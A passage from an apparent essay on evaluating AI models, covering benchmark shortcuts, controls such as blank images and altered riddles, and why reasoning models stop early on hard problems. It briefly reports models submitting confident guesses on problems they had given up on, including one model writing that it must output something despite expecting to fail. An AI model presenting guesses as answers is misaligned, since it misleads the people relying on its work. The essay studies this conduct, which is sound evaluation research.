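By this formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer about 44% of the VideoMME questions without the video, and GPT-5 about 31%. These shares are large given that the test's makers had removed the questions that the leading model of the time could answer without watching. Newer models can exploit clues that the older one missed, so the evaluator has to repeat the measurement for each model.

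The evaluator should allow for simple strategies other than random choice. If the right option always comes third, a model that always picks the third option scores 100% without any picture. The evaluator should shuffle the options and also calculate the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

Reading the questions that models answer without seeing the video helps in building variants on which guessing fails. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the question is where someone is pouring cooking oil, and the options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok. A model can rule out the first three as wasteful, but that reasoning would fail if the video showed someone pouring the oil into the sink. In another example, the question is how a cookie changes when someone decorates it, and the word "decorated" gives away the answer "more colorful". A variant of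 that question needs different wording as well as a different video.

People are not very good at spotting in advance which questions about an image can be answered without it. For *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia diagrams and discarded those that an automatic check could answer without the image. Four annotators then examined the same 300 diagrams. One judged that every question needed its diagram, while another judged that 21% of the diagrams had at least one question that didn't. When Chi and colleagues replaced the diagrams with blank images, some of the 15 open models they tested identified the diagrams' parts about as well as they had with the real ones.

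Chi and colleagues also tested for two other shortcuts, but less directly. They checked for memorised images by redrawing the facts in each diagram as a plain graph. The models averaged about 85% on the original diagrams and 83% on the graphs, which Chi and colleagues read as slight evidence that models remember the originals. But the models scored 91% when given the same facts as sentences, so the graphs may have been hard to read. Chi and colleagues checked for recalled knowledge by comparing questions about a diagram's parts, where the models scored 81%, with questions that draw more on general knowledge, where they scored 86 to 88%. The gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. Removing the image avoids this problem because the questions stay the same.

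### Whether the model uses the shortcut

A high score without the picture shows that a shortcut would work, but the model might still look at the picture when it has one. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT, a system that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, relied on the instruction in some scenes much more than in others. They kept each scene fixed and swapped its instruction for that of another task the robot could do there. In a scene that supported ten tasks, where only the instruction identified the right one, the robot carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout of the objects had always predicted the task, it did so in 0 to 1% of trials and carried on with the usual task.

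Xie and Alanwar then tried to create a shortcut. They retrained the system on images with a coloured square in one corner, and the colour alone was enough to identify the task. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the robot still followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a version trained without squares, so it had not learned the shortcut. Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the system could already read instructions, which were enough to fit the training data without using the square.

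An evaluator who blamed a failure on the squares in the training data would have been wrong. To show that a model uses a shortcut, an evaluator needs items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and must check whether the model's errors are the ones the shortcut predicts. Only some of the errors fit that prediction for a second robot system, π0.5, which carried out the new instruction in 28% of the layout scenes and the usual task in 30%. It completed neither in the other 42%, which fits a system influenced by two conflicting cues better than one that relies on the layout alone.

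### Pictures that contradict expectations

Wang and colleagues, whose paper opens with the three-legged peacock, carried out the full procedure on five visual tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object was facing, and saying where one object was relative to another. The usual answer was correct for 650 ordinary images and wrong for 510 prior-conflicting images, such as one of a diamond-shaped stop sign.

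Google's Gemini produced the altered images. Wang and colleagues also had it redraw the ordinary ones, so that a model couldn't distinguish the two kinds by whether an image looked generated. Two people then answered the question for every image without knowing the intended answer. An image stayed in the test only if both gave the intended answer and found the picture clear. Of 936 candidate conflicting images, 426 failed this check, including nearly two thirds of the leg-counting images. Without the check, bad pictures could have caused a large part of the models' apparent failure.

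The control set consisted of plain coloured shapes. The open model Qwen3-VL 32B gave the right count for 94% of the pictures of circles but only 4% of the conflicting pictures of animals. This contrast suggests that the model was able to count legs, but doesn't prove it, because legs overlap and blend into the background in ways that circles don't.

To test that, Wang and colleagues gave the model in-context demonstrations, which are worked examples in the prompt, each with an image, a question and the right answer. They used from 0 to 32 demonstrations, mixing ordinary and conflicting images and including every possible answer about equally often. They never included the image under test, and they averaged the results over ten different sets.

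For the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on conflicting images and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. The next table gives the change for each task.

| Task | Conflicting images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of sign | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position | +12.3 | +2.9 |

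Nearly all the improvement was on the images where the usual answer was wrong, as expected if the demonstrations weakened the model's reliance on that answer. Demonstrations often help just by showing a model how to format its answer or which answers are allowed, but that should have raised both columns by similar amounts, because both kinds of image came with the same questions and options.

The 32B model's accuracy on ordinary images was already high, but it could still have improved. The model got 86.9% of them right without demonstrations, which left 13 points of room. With 16 demonstrations, its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 points, while its accuracy on conflicting ones rose by 15.1.

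The exact sizes of the gains are less certain than the pattern. The five gains on conflicting images in the table average 27.2 points, or about 23 points when weighted by the number of images. For the 32B model, the gain on conflicting colours is 15.3 points in one of the paper's breakdowns and 26.7 points in another, where accuracy rises from 70.0% to 96.7%. In every version of these figures, the two largest models gained more on conflicting images than on ordinary ones. The 4B and 8B models improved less, and their gains were less concentrated on the conflicting images.

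Wang and colleagues also varied what the demonstrations contained. The table shows the 32B model's results on all the leg-counting images, ordinary and conflicting combined.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| 16 of counting legs | 54.4% |
| The same 16 with blank images | 28.4% |
| 16 of counting plain shapes | 43.5% |
| 16 of naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
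| 16 of naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |

Neither a longer prompt nor a list of possible answers helped without the images. The plain shapes are the most informative case because they produced about half of the full gain without showing any animals. The model can't have learned from them that unusual animals are common in this test, or what a third leg looks like. The shapes more likely prompted it to count.

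### Hiding the misleading part of the picture

Demonstrations always leave some doubt about whether they taught the model something new, so Wang and colleagues tried a method without them. They labelled each patch of an image with approximate words, based on how the model represents it, and blocked the patches that matched the usual answer. For the three-legged peacock, they blocked patches labelled "peacock" and left patches labelled "leg" visible. They also blocked patches with both labels, so the method may have hidden some of the legs too.

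| Leg-counting images, no demonstrations | Qwen3-VL 32B | Gemma-4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 32.1% | 40.9% |
| Random patches blocked | 28.2% | 36.5% |
| Misleading patches blocked | 46.3% | 58.8% |

Both models counted legs more accurately when Wang and colleagues blocked the misleading patches of the picture. Blocking the same number of random patches made them less accurate, so the improvement came from removing the misleading patches in particular. The models also improved on the other four tasks, though by only 2 to 6 points for direction and position. Those two tasks have no usual answer, so the researchers had to block the object's identity instead. Masking gives the model no examples to learn from, so when it improves counting, the model must already have had some ability to count legs, which the rest of the picture was suppressing.

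The method needs access to the model's internal activity, so an outside tester usually can't apply it to a commercial model. Cropping the picture until the species is hard to recognise would be a rough substitute.

### Where the demonstrations stopped helping

The demonstrations helped less on conflicting images of animals with four or five legs than on those of animals with fewer. The usual answer was wrong in all of these images, so the demonstrations should have helped about equally if that answer had been the only obstacle. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model counts less reliably as the number of legs grows.

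They checked this on 450 pictures of plain shapes, 50 for each number from 8 to 16, so facts about animals couldn't interfere. The effect of demonstrations varied by number, and for some numbers, such as 10 and 15, accuracy was lower than without them. Demonstrations can apparently bring out counting that already works, but here they didn't make unreliable counting reliable. This makes it less likely that the demonstrations taught the model to count in the smaller cases, and the failure on these larger numbers looks more like a capacity limit.

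### Reworded problems and changed rules

Tests of this kind on text became well known through school math problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, an August 2026 paper, recounts the early results. In 2023, researchers found that adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem could cause models to make mistakes. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from a standard test called GSM8K and made 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. They reported that accuracy fell across 25 models, and by up to 65% when they added an irrelevant clause. They took this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning.

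*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 of those models, using new names and numbers in the problems. The drop was statistically significant for only 8. The comparison depends on the original 100 problems, and a score of 80% on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, so a fall of a few points may be due to chance.

They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a problem, so that each extra digit adds 1. Allowing for this sum explained half of the remaining cases. Those models may have been worse at arithmetic with long numbers, whether or not they had memorised the problems.

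Newer models handle this sort of rewording better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewording did little harm, but all four models performed badly when instructions conflicted or the problem was impossible to solve.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger text version of the peacock test. In one familiar riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Fascendini and colleagues made 30 such pairs and gave each item ten times to each of nine models, with no reasoning tokens before the answer.

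The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, they had looked for a trick, as the suspected shortcut predicts. A group of 100 people showed the reverse pattern, getting 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the altered versions right, so the altered versions were evidently not inherently harder, at least for people.

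Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well the models remembered each riddle by giving them the first 40% of its text and asking them to continue. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. This points to recall rather than a general weakness at word problems, which would lower both scores.

But the comparison with people is flawed, because each person answered three riddles and three altered versions in one sitting and might have noticed that some had no trick, while each model saw one item at a time. Some altered questions, such as what to call a fly with wings, are also odd enough that a reader might reasonably suspect a trick. A third version that put the same facts in plain prose would show whether the models struggle with the content or only with the riddle form.

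*The Model Says Walk* (March 2026) includes a control of this kind. The main question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to have a car cleaned. Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to be there, but six of the seven models tested preferred walking. The control question replaces the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is right for short distances. On both questions, the models' preference moved towards driving as the distance grew, and the need to bring the car shifted it by a roughly constant amount. That need therefore affected the models' preference, but too little to outweigh the short distance. Hiding the distance moved all seven towards driving, much as hiding the peacock made it easier for models to count its legs.

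Other tests change the rules of a problem so that remembered facts give the wrong answer. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7B model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on such problems, and a 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. More recent models still have trouble with changed premises. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models to trace the consequences of a hypothetical change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the six models tested, but both fell well short of a perfect score. The answers are long and open-ended, so the errors may come from the difficulty of following many consequences as well as from relying on real-world facts.

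The same doubt applies to a recent failure by GPT-6 Astra. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested it on 12 tasks in retrograde chess, where the solver works out which moves could have led to a position. The model attempted each task twice and failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts, or 18 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope suspects that the training data contain too few explanations of this kind of reasoning, but the tasks could also be hard for any solver. An evaluator could attribute the failures to unfamiliarity only if the model can solve ordinary chess problems of matched difficulty.

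Failures on unfamiliar material can also go out of date quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 "Snowflake" Sudoku puzzles in April 2026. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were solving hard ones almost every time. The two sets of puzzles came from different versions of the generator, so the comparison isn't exact. The later success also doesn't show that the April models had the ability and failed to use it, since the newer models may have gained it in training.

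### When the variant is harder in itself

A variant can lower the score just by being harder, as the larger numbers in the mathematics problems did. Some variants add a new task. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambles the text of mathematics problems, and the model has to restore the original before solving it. With one kind of scrambling, a 7B model wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per problem and got none right.

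Unscrambling the text is an added demand, so a control should test it separately. Suppose a model correctly unscrambles 60% of the problems and solves 90% of the originals. If the two steps are independent, it should solve about 54% of the scrambled problems. Only a score well below that would suggest that the model depends on familiar wording.

When the variant adds no separate step, the evaluator can compare the original and variant sets on anything likely to affect the score, such as the size of the numbers or the length of the text, and ask people to answer both. The evaluator can also test a paraphrase that keeps the right answer the same. If the paraphrase lowers the score as much as the variant does, the drop comes mostly from the model's sensitivity to wording, not from the changed answer.

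The measured loss of accuracy also depends on how the evaluator selects the variants. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), which changes the meaning of mathematics problems, Grok 3 lost 1.1% of its accuracy when every variant was kept and 14.0% under the strictest filter. An evaluator should choose the filter before seeing any model's answers, and should never keep a variant because a model got it wrong.

### When the model finds another shortcut

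A model may pass the variant without using the intended method, for instance by answering "three" for any odd-looking bird. Wang and colleagues made this harder by giving the altered animals one to five legs and showing animals in six colours.

Their direction task is weaker in this respect. Objects faced up or down in every conflicting image and in no ordinary image. A model could learn from the demonstrations to answer "up" or "down" whenever a pose looks odd, and it would then be right about half the time without working out the direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets share no answers and describe the task as a test of rare directions. The 39.8-point gain on this task, the largest of the five, is therefore the least convincing.

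The best protection is to make each possible answer correct for some ordinary items and some conflicting ones, and to keep scoring the ordinary items. The 235B model lost 6.3 points on ordinary leg pictures after the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable counting, but the demonstrations could also have made the model too ready to report an unusual number. Checking the wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations, since a miscount should usually be off by one in either direction.

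### When the examples teach or mislead

Demonstrations can teach a skill that the model didn't have before, so success after them is weak evidence of what it could do at the start. Three of Wang and colleagues' controls address this problem. Examples from different material can't teach the details of the tested items, masking provides no examples, and the pictures with 8 to 16 shapes test whether a few examples are enough to teach the skill where it is weak. A further check is to give wrong answers in the demonstrations. With the answers to 32 of them shuffled, the 235B model fell from 81.1% to 57.5% on plain shapes, while the 2B model barely changed. The small model evidently made little use of the examples, so demonstrations are a poor way to find out what it can do.

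Earlier items in the same conversation can also give the model a habit, just as people who began with the easier phase of the colour experiment kept watching only the top colours. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a test for this, in which experimenters place a wrong answer or an unusual but correct solution earlier in the conversation and count how often the model repeats it. Starting a new session for each item avoids the problem. If the items need demonstrations, the evaluator should use several sets in different orders and balance the answers, so that copying the most frequent or the last answer gives no advantage.

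### Why failure counts for less than success

A model that passes a well-controlled variant has done the task, at least under those conditions. If it keeps failing, it may lack the ability, or it may still be using the cheaper strategy. Suppose a model with the ability passes the variant 60% of the time, and one without it passes 5% of the time through guessing or another shortcut. If the evaluator starts with even odds, a pass raises the probability that the model has the ability to 92%, while a failure lowers it only to 30%. For a failure to count as heavily as a pass, models with the ability would have to fail the variant less than 8% of the time.

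Few variants are that dependable, because a change meant to help the model can lower its accuracy. Qwen3.5 4B counted plain circles correctly in 95% of pictures with no demonstrations but in only 23% with 16 demonstrations, though it obviously hadn't lost the ability to count. Wang and colleagues suggest that the long prompt may be the cause, since 16 or 32 demonstrations with images can take up more than 100,000 tokens. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 100 of 100 trials with a short prompt that listed reasoning steps. When the same steps were part of a longer prompt like those used in commercial products, it answered correctly 0 to 30% of the time.

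An earlier study by Vo and colleagues found that demonstrations hardly helped models count the legs of altered animals. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of demonstrations and the lack of variety in their answers, so the earlier result does not prove a capacity limit.

An evaluator can make a failure more informative by showing that the same method works for the same model on another task. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 32B correctly named 96.7% of the conflicting colours but correctly counted only 35.8% of the conflicting legs. The colour result shows that demonstrations can teach the model to override its prior knowledge of an animal, so the remaining counting errors are better evidence of weak counting than they would be alone. They don't prove it, because the model's tendency to give an animal's usual number of legs may be harder to override than its tendency to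 give the usual colour.

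## Varying the effort and the stakes

A task variant exposes a shortcut by changing the problem. An evaluator can also keep the problem the same and change how long the model reasons or how much a right answer is worth. The main reason to try this is that some models write fewer reasoning tokens on the hardest problems than on slightly easier ones, even with most of their budget left, which looks very much like skipped work.

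### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Another involved ferrying pairs of people across a river. The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the result.

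As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size until shortly before that point, then fell, although most runs were well below the 64,000-token limit. The drop in tokens was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models' reasoning scales.

Alex Lawsen soon published a short reply, which he drafted with the model Claude Opus and later called a joke. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the experiment counted such cases as failures. He also noted that a full list of moves for a large tower may not fit within the token limit. If a move takes about 10 tokens, the list takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13.

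Neither point explains where the failures start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. It began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, where listing the moves takes only about 2,600 tokens.

A steep collapse can also happen without any change of strategy. If each move is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is

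$$q^{\,2^{n}-1}.$$

If *q*, the probability of making each move correctly, is 0.99, the model would succeed 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. Occasional wrong moves could explain the drop in accuracy, but not the drop in the amount of reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they wrote a correct one. The models evidently knew the method but failed to carry out a long run of steps.

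In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. On solvable versions of the river puzzle, the models got more than 100 pairs across. Versions that large need a boat for at least four people, which makes it possible to solve them by repeating a simple pattern. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

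### From parsing to guessing

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise and fall in a task that also let them see how the strategy changed. The model gets a made-up grammar with up to several hundred rules, such as "S can become A followed by B", and a string of up to 50 symbols. The task is to determine whether the rules can produce the string. With the standard methods, the work grows with the cube of the string's length, so 50 symbols take 125 times as much work as 10.

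On the largest grammars, all eight models did no better than chance. The best model, o3, averaged 70% over the whole test, where guessing gives 50%. As the strings got longer, the models wrote more until they reached about a tenth of their token limit, and then wrote less.

Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models into attempts to apply the rules and guesses based on what seemed likely. One model, for example, rejected a string because it lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. The shift towards such guesses began at about the string length where the amount of reasoning peaked.

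OpenAI doesn't reveal the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so Petty and colleagues inferred the same shift in these models from their falling token counts. That inference could be wrong, because the cubic growth applies to the worst case and a model might validly reject some long strings after spotting one impossible piece. But a model that often found such quick proofs would do much better than chance on long strings.

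### Unsolved mathematics

The models in those two experiments date from the first half of 2025. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 113 mathematics problems, 103 of which were unsolved when the set was compiled. It ranked the unsolved problems by how large an advance a solution would need. The table shows the average length of failed runs, in thousands of tokens.

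| Model | Already solved by people | Probably within reach | Needs new insights | Would be a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

Three of the five models wrote steadily less as the problems got harder, while Kimi K2.6 wrote most on the hardest ones. The drop for Claude Opus 4.6 looks larger than it is. About 20,000 of the 28,000 tokens in that drop come between the first two columns, and the first column is based on only seven failed runs, because the model solved three of the ten problems that people had already solved.

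Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82,400 tokens when it failed and 43,800 when it succeeded, so failure in itself didn't make the runs short. The three open models changed their approach more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, and at most 1% of their answers contained repetitive loops. On one problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and submitted a guess. Some of its reasoning referred to time pressure, though neither the problem nor the instructions mentioned a time limit.

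A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems, compared with 3 for Claude Opus 4.6, and wrote less than half as much on average. Six of its solutions were to problems from the unsolved group. So a stronger model could solve some of the problems the older model gave up on, without more reasoning. This doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 could have solved any of them by continuing.

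### Why a model might stop early

It can be sensible to stop using the full method when a problem gets harder. In the grammar task, suppose the full method is right 95% of the time on a string of 10 symbols and takes 1 unit of effort, while on a string of 50 it is right 70% of the time and takes 125 units. A guess takes almost no effort and is right half the time. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, the full method is worth using on the short string if a right answer is worth more than about 2.2 units of effort, and on the long string only if it is worth more than 625.

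Training may also have given the model a habit of stopping, perhaps because long attempts at hard problems seldom earned a reward. Or a long calculation may have gone wrong or become so muddled that the model lost track of its place and ended with whatever it had. The next table shows the effects we would expect from three changes under each explanation.

| Reason for stopping | Model made to continue | Right answers worth more | Model restarted from a correct halfway point |
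|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible stop | Some gain, but small for the tokens spent | Reasons for longer | Finishes if the remaining work is worth doing |
| Learned habit | Larger gain if it has the skill | No change | May stop early again |
| Lost thread | Little gain | No gain in accuracy | Gets further |

Models often fail to stop when they should, which is already some evidence against sensible stopping as a general account. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a number game in which the player combines up to eight numbers to reach a target. When the prompt did not invite the models to decline a problem, they almost never did, even on problems they usually got wrong. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 gave the value of an expression as 0.3 when it was 0.6. When the prompt did invite declining, Qwen3-32B's attempts at problems beyond its ability were two to three times as long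 as its responses declining them.

The absence of refusals isn't conclusive, because standard reinforcement learning gives a refusal and a wrong answer the same low reward, so a model that has given up on a problem gets no less reward for guessing than for refusing. The long attempts at problems the model can't solve are harder to reconcile with the idea that it is carefully saving effort.

A model's internal activity may even contain the information it would need to abandon a hopeless attempt. In *Stop Before You Fail* (2025), Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four models just after each had read a mathematics question. The classifiers predicted with about 97 to 99% accuracy whether the model would solve it. Part of that accuracy may have come from detecting how hard the question was, or which competition it came from. Zhang and colleagues used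 such warning signs to cut hopeless attempts short, which saved 63 to 94% of the tokens and largely preserved the models' accuracy.

Models also stop too early. *R³-Bench*, the shared-budget benchmark, had annotators examine problems that a model had solved alone but missed in a session of six problems. With a fairly generous budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 38 to 67% of these misses. A model that quits problems it can solve and persists with ones it can't is poor at predicting when more effort will help.

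### Making the model continue

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept their 32-billion-parameter model reasoning whenever it tried to stop, by removing the end marker and adding the word "Wait". Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%. The gain was two more problems out of 30, but it shows that a model's own stopping point isn't always the best one. Doing this too often sent the model into loops.

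When a run fails on a problem where the reasoning got shorter, the evaluator should make the model continue, then compare the result with spending the same number of extra tokens on fresh attempts. Without that comparison, the evaluator can't tell whether a gain came merely from having a second try. Shojaee et al. and Petty et al. recorded where their models stopped but didn't make them continue, so their experiments can't show in this way whether the models stopped out of habit or lost track of the problem.

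Raising the token limit is easier but less informative, because a model that stops early leaves the extra tokens unused. Higher effort settings have a similar weakness. In Shojaee and colleagues' tests, o3-mini's reasoning got shorter on the largest puzzles at both medium and high effort, which fits Hu and Wang's finding that the setting acts as a ceiling. On the unsolved mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 at its extra-high setting and 13 at its maximum, using an average of 31,400 and 37,100 tokens respectively. However, the extra-high run used different software, and with only one attempt per problem, a difference of three could easily be chance.

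Restarting the model at each step has had a much larger effect. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues divided the Tower of Hanoi into single moves. They gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the method, the current position and the previous move, and asked it for the next one. The system chose each move by a vote across several calls to the model. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

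A model weaker than those that collapsed at eight disks could therefore do every step. For this puzzle, the evidence favours slips and losing track over a missing skill. But the system both corrected slips by voting and gave the model a clean start, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. An evaluator could separate the two effects by running the same system without voting, using one call per move.

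### Training that shortens reasoning

Developers sometimes teach models to reason less, because reasoning tokens cost money. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models under a token limit that they tightened in stages. An answer that didn't arrive within the limit earned no reward. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote half as much on the 2024 AIME, and its accuracy fell by only about 2%.

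An average like this can hide a larger loss on the problems that need long reasoning. If one problem in ten needs it, and accuracy on those problems drops by 20 percentage points, the overall score falls by only 2 points. If an evaluator later found the model failing on long problems, the length limit would be the cause, and the evaluator could check this by running the version from before that training.

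Rewarding refusals has a similar effect. Guan and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Among the problems Qwen3-14B failed to solve, the share it answered wrongly rather than refused fell from 78.6% to 1.0%. If *p* is the chance of a right answer, an attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so it beats a refusal only when *p* is above one half. A model that followed this rule perfectly would refuse a problem it could solve 40% of the time. A user willing to make several attempts could use that ability, but a capability evaluation that recorded the refusal as inability would miss it.

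### Strategies that follow the problem

A model could save computation by changing methods as well as by stopping early. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether models change methods when a task gets larger. In the task, a light is controlled by only two of a set of switches. The model sees the results of several trials, is told the rule that connects the two switches to the light, and has to work out which two they are.

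To find the two switches that control a light, the model can check each pair against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one rules out. Checking requires keeping only one pair in mind at a time, while elimination requires keeping track of many but can be much faster. Suppose there are 16 switches, which make 120 pairs, and the light comes on only when both of the important switches are on. If eight switches are on and the light is on, the two must be among those eight, which leaves 28 pairs. If the light instead comes on when exactly one of the two is on, the same trial leaves 64 pairs, so elimination is less effective.

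Models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families mostly checked pairs when there were three switches, and turned to elimination as the number grew. They used elimination less under the "exactly one" rule, and the Qwen models hardly used it there at all. The models also wrote more as the problems grew. Their output didn't shrink on the largest problems, perhaps because these were still within their ability. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout.

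Hu and colleagues conclude that models can become resource-rational without any reward for saving computation. The models' strategy depended on the kind of problem, as it would in a resource-rational system. But the study never varied the value of a right answer or the penalty for each token, so it can't show that the models weigh one against the other. A model that had learned in training to use elimination on long lists would behave the same way. Problem size also explained only a modest part of which strategy a model used, and the strategies were classified by another model, which agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

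### Exams with a shared budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam and instructions to maximise the total score. In one version, each question had a visible, randomly assigned value between 1 and 15 points.

Suppose a model has 5,000 tokens left and two questions remain, each needing 4,000. If one is worth 15 points and the other 1, a model that weighs points against tokens will choose the 15-point question wherever it appears in the exam. Over many exams, such a model should therefore spend more tokens on questions worth more points. The table shows the rank correlation between the number of tokens spent on a question and each of three features of the question. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated,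 and −1 means they are reversed.

| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens for the later ones. Point values made almost no difference on average, but this varied by model. On the longest exams, the three Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.17 to 0.23 with point value, while the two DeepSeek-V4 models, which are newer, had correlations of about zero.

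Models lost points by answering exam questions in the order given. When the easy questions carried the most points, moving the hard ones to the front lowered the two DeepSeek-V4 models' scores by 16 to 19 percentage points on average. In one set of 10-question exams, the seven models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they couldn't answer when given each one by itself with a budget of 40,960 tokens. On the 20-question exams, every model would have scored higher, by 5 points on average, if it had received each question separately with an equal share of the budget. On the 5-question exams, the shared budget gave slightly better scores.

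Asking the models to plan their use of tokens helped them reach more questions. On the longest exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54% of the questions instead of 40%. But they spread their effort more evenly rather than directing it to the questions worth more points, and the Qwen3 models' small correlations between effort and point value shrank.

Fan and colleagues had to estimate the effort spent on each question by splitting each model's reasoning wherever it named a question. This method can assign some tokens to the wrong question, but such errors can't explain why scores fell when the hard questions came first.

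### What the same model can do alone

A model might neglect later questions because it can't answer them. *R³-Bench* checks for this by comparing each model with its own record on single problems. The experimenters ran every problem alone at several budget levels, five times at each, and calculated which division of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. That division beat the model's actual result in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and access to tools, and tied in the other. Without tools, the average difference was 1.16 problems out of six.

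The figure of 71 out of 72 is less striking than it sounds because the best allocation is chosen with hindsight. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time at each of four budget levels. With five runs per level, the highest of the four observed success rates will average about 72%. Choosing the levels with the best observed rates therefore overestimates how many right answers new runs would produce, although the choice is limited because higher levels use more of the total budget.

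A simpler comparison divides the budget equally. With the looser budget and no tools, the equal split beat the model's own allocation for three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). This comparison is also generous to the alternative, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded success fits within a sixth of the budget. A problem that the model solves 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five runs.

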